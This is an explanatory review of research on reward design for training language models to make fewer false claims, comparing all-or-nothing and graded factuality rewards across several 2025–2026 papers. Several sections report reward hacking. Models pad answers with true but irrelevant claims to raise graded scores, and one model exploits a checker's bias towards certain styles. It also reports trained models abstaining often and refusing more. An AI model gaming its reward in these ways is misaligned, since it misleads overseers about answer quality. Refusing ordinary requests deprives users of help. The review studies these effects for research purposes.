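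The all-or-nothing rule gives no extra reward for padding, but it also gives none for adding a useful fact. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims is free of errors 36% of the time and an answer with 5 claims 77% of the time. The safest reply is therefore very short, vague or "I don't know". Once an answer contains one false claim, further false claims do not lower its reward.

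### An all-or-nothing reward in training

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) nevertheless got their best results in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* with an all-or-nothing reward, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, open reasoning models that had already been fully post-trained. They took prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's models and kept those whose answers contained checkable facts.

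For each prompt, the team collected up to ten web pages in advance. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages closest to the model's answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checks the whole answer against them for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any. Because this checker doesn't split the answer into claims, training ran two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

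The main graded baseline used VeriScore as the reward, which was apparently just the share of claims that the documents supported. Another used a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. All reinforcement learning runs used GRPO. The team also tried supervised tuning on the most accurate of eight sampled answers, and DPO on pairs with a large gap in accuracy. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. In the tests, a claim counts as false if the evidence does not support it. The last column covers ten tests, including AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges replies to general requests.

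| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

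The 39.3% reduction in hallucination that the paper reports is relative, from 61.9% to 37.5%, so more than a third of the trained model's claims were still false. The graded reward achieved most of the same reduction, and on one of the two sets of long answers the hallucination rates were almost equal, at 29.5% and 29.2%. The side effects differed much more. The graded reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while Binary RAR lowered it by 0.8. Neither reward changed mathematics and programming scores much.

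With the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR's lead grew on long answers (37.7% false claims against 46.9%) and shrank on AlpacaEval (43.0 against 38.4).

The trained 8-billion-parameter model made fewer errors mainly by leaving claims out. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after). False claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5. On the short PopQA questions, the model abstained 55% of the time. When the prompt required an answer, it was right about 20% of the time, as often as before training, so it had become more selective without learning or forgetting many facts.

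### Coarseness, noise or harshness

Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the result to the coarseness of the pass-or-fail reward. A graded score gives partial credit for changes in style, so a model can raise it with true but vague or irrelevant statements. In their example, the model trained on VeriScore gives general advice, while the one trained on Binary RAR gives specific details. They also argue that a pass-or-fail signal is less noisy.

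Two further experiments varied how coarse the reward was. In one, they turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a cut-off at 0.5, and the model's general usefulness still suffered. A coarse reward is therefore not enough to prevent this, although the cut-off is also very lenient, since it passes an answer with nearly half its claims unsupported. In the other, they kept the Binary RAR checker but had it rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the model learned to exploit the checker's bias towards certain styles. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because only the scale of the reward changed. But a 0-to-10 rating can also give partial credit to an answer with a small error, which Binary RAR never does.

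Noise may have hurt the graded reward because GRPO magnifies small differences. If all eight answers to a prompt are 80% accurate, but the checker mistakenly scores half of them at 78% and half at 82%, their advantages are −1 and +1. Under an all-or-nothing rule, all eight would earn 0 because each contains an error, so the prompt would have no effect on training.

An all-or-nothing reward is also sensitive to checker mistakes, which add to the pressure to write short answers. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, a fully correct answer fails 33% of the time when it has 20 claims and 10% of the time when it has 5. If the reward were instead the share of claims the checker accepts, both answers would lose 2% on average.

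The two checkers also make different kinds of mistakes. VeriScore requires evidence for each claim, whereas Binary RAR only checks for evidence against the answer. Amatya and colleagues' audit found that VeriScore's rejections were much less reliable than its approvals, so a reward built on it will often penalise true but obscure details. That would push a model towards well-documented generalities, like those in the example. Binary RAR has the opposite weakness, because an invented citation may pass if no page contradicts it. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested a graded reward equal to the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. The model drifted towards true but less relevant claims, so checking for contradiction instead of support cannot explain the whole advantage either.

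Binary RAR also penalizes wrong answers even more heavily than Schulman wanted. On a short question, a correct answer and "I don't know" both earn 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. The answer threshold is therefore 100%, which is equivalent to an infinite penalty for wrong answers. Since abstaining never earns less than answering, only the KL penalty and limited training keep the model answering.

The KL penalty is weak here. Qwen3-8B was trained with a β of 0.001 and initially abstained on 8% of PopQA questions. With that β and starting rate, an optimally trained model would answer only when it was more than 99% sure. The trained model was right in 40% of the PopQA answers it still gave, so training ended far from that optimum. The team stopped a run if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the rule evidently did not keep it within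 that limit. In another test, Binary RAR with a β of 0.001 produced short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

These experiments cannot separate the effect of a coarse reward from that of a harsh one, because a reward that fails an answer for a single error is both. A clearer test would compare pass-or-fail rewards that tolerate zero, one or three errors, along with a graded reward that loses most of its value at the first error.

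### Graded rewards with a relevance term

Work on graded rewards for long answers goes back to 2023. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues collected human feedback on parts of an answer and on different types of error. Tian and colleagues had an automatic checker score a model's own answers, then trained the model with DPO on pairs ranked by those scores. The training kept the order of the scores but discarded how far apart they were.

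Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used the scores themselves. Working mostly at Meta, they sped up VeriScore from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds, fast enough to use during reinforcement learning. Their reward is

r = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · R,

where F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The first term measures accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

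The 1 added to T prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. In the earlier example, the long answer scores 18/21 = 0.857 on the first term and the short one scores 5/6 = 0.833, although the short one scores higher under the plain share.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

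| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
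| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second reward gave the highest share of supported claims, but its answers had the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged them. The model had padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term to the accuracy reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered the share of supported claims by only 1.6 points.

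This suggests that the graded baseline in *Train for Truth* did badly on AlpacaEval partly because its reward did not measure relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO, which reduced the influence of small differences caused by noise. Reinforcement learning produced only part of the gain, since supervised tuning on accurate answers had already raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 55.9%. DPO then reached 67.8%, almost as high as reinforcement learning, but with a win rate of 37.8%.

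In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward more directly. They trained each of four models twice with GRPO, once on Binary RAR and once on a graded VeriScore reward that included detail and relevance. Each score below is an average over five sets of prompts and combines the share of claims that are supported with their number.

| Model | Before training | Graded reward | Binary RAR |
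|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither brought a real improvement to the two smaller Qwen models, on which Chen, Asai and colleagues reported large gains. The measure may partly explain this, because its score rises with the number of supported claims, so a model that drops false claims but also loses a few true ones gains little. The measure also resembles the graded reward more than the binary one. Even so, a general advantage for coarse rewards should have shown up somewhere in these results.

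Luo and colleagues' own method labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then removes or tones down anything in the answer that depends on unreliable steps, and the researchers train the model on the labels and the revised answers. This method scored higher than both rewards on all four models, reaching 69.1 on Qwen3-8B and 71.8 on Llama. Teaching a model to recognise its doubtful claims may therefore matter more than how finely a reward grades the finished answer.

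### A failed reproduction

Amatya and colleagues give reason to be cautious about all these gains. They reran five published training methods, including Meta's but not Binary RAR, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no substantial improvement over the original model. Some results got much worse. For example, training with Meta's reward reduced the share of TruthfulQA questions the model answered correctly from 41.6% to 23.1%.

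The reproduction does not refute the published result, because it ran Meta's method for only 400 steps, a tenth of the original training, and updated only a small set of added weights. In Meta's own setup, the share of supported claims rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two sets of prompts, but the number of supported claims fell.

Amatya and colleagues also report that 36% of the biographies from the model trained with Meta's reward contained true but irrelevant claims, and that the reward rose with the number of such claims. They describe this as the model exploiting the reward, which is clearly possible even with the reward's relevance term. But the share was between 36% and 46% for every method that wrote long answers, which puts this model at the bottom of the range. The figures therefore do not show that Meta's reward made padding more common.

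### Paying for what an answer should contain

A relevance score records a judge's overall rating of an answer, but not which facts are missing. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead gave each prompt a rubric of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model each drafted a rubric, and a third model merged them. The coverage score C runs from 0 to 1, and optional points count only once the answer covers every required one.

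The experiments compared rewards built from C, G and R. G is an all-or-nothing score for having no unsupported or contradicted sentences, and R is a small bonus for beating the original model's answer. The table shows the share of fully supported answers and the average coverage.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: full support | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek 8B: full support | DeepSeek 8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
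| None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.46 | 20.6% | 0.36 |
| G | 41.2% | 0.33 | 51.2% | 0.16 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 25.8% | 0.48 | 49.9% | 0.46 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R | 27.3% | 0.50 | 38.2% | 0.46 |
| C | 9.7% | 0.55 | 14.9% | 0.53 |

Here the all-or-nothing reward led both models to write fewer claims and cover less of what the prompts asked for. Creative writing also got worse, with Qwen's win rate against a fixed rival falling from 20.8% to 10.8%. With the three-part reward, it rose to 29.2% instead.

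The benefit of adding coverage to the reward varied by model. For the DeepSeek model, giving coverage half the weight nearly tripled it and lowered full support by only 1.3 points. For Qwen, the same change erased most of the gain in support. The coverage figures are biased towards the rubric rewards because the tests use the same kind of rubrics as training, but the creative-writing test doesn't have this bias.

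This all-or-nothing reward was stricter than Binary RAR because an answer failed if any sentence lacked support, even if nothing contradicted that sentence. Chen, Asai and colleagues also chose β and the stopping point to protect other skills, so their good result seems to depend on those choices as well as on the two-level reward.

Rewarding coverage alone can encourage guessing, as the last row of the table shows. If a rubric requires a fact that the model does not know, the model can earn the point only by guessing. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by basing its checklist on facts that the original model can already state correctly. A method that does not reward coverage can instead discourage the model from answering. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which trained customer-support agents, a reward with no incentive to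 supply missing information led to fewer fabrications, but also to fewer answers and a poorer match with what customers wanted.

None of Wang, Yang and colleagues' rewards helped models write biographies from memory. The share of biographies that were fully supported stayed near zero throughout.

### What developers disclose

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes how its developers handle this trade-off in a medical model trained with a penalty for false claims. They reject the simplest penalty, the share of claims that are false, because a model can game it in long answers. They group similar claims so that repetition doesn't count, give more weight to more salient claims, and vary the strength of the penalty with how well the answer performs its medical task.

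Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues described an experiment with rubrics in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog in June 2026. They had a language model generate realistic conversations, each with its own rubric, to test traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. In one, a user cannot find a clinical trial that the model cited earlier and asks whether it is real. To satisfy the rubric, the model should retract the claim clearly, avoid invented citations and offer only claims that the user can check.

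The team replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on the normal mixture alone, using the same amount of computing. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Jagadeesh and colleagues' full paper reports that the gains in health were especially large on measures of factual accuracy and avoiding errors, but the main text gives no separate figures for these.

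A control run links the gains to the reward. The team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the rubrics improved significantly on seven. The evaluations include medical questions, but none directly counts fabricated claims.

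Some of the change came from extra caution, as refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. In cases where neither model refused, the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, including medical question answering.

This is fairly good evidence that changing what a reward measures can make answers more accurate. It does not show whether recording how much better one answer is than another helps, because the control reward differed in content and the team did not compare finer and coarser versions of the same rubric. Jagadeesh and colleagues also report that OpenAI's released models improved steadily on these traits from o3 to GPT-5.5, but they do not attribute this to a particular change of reward.
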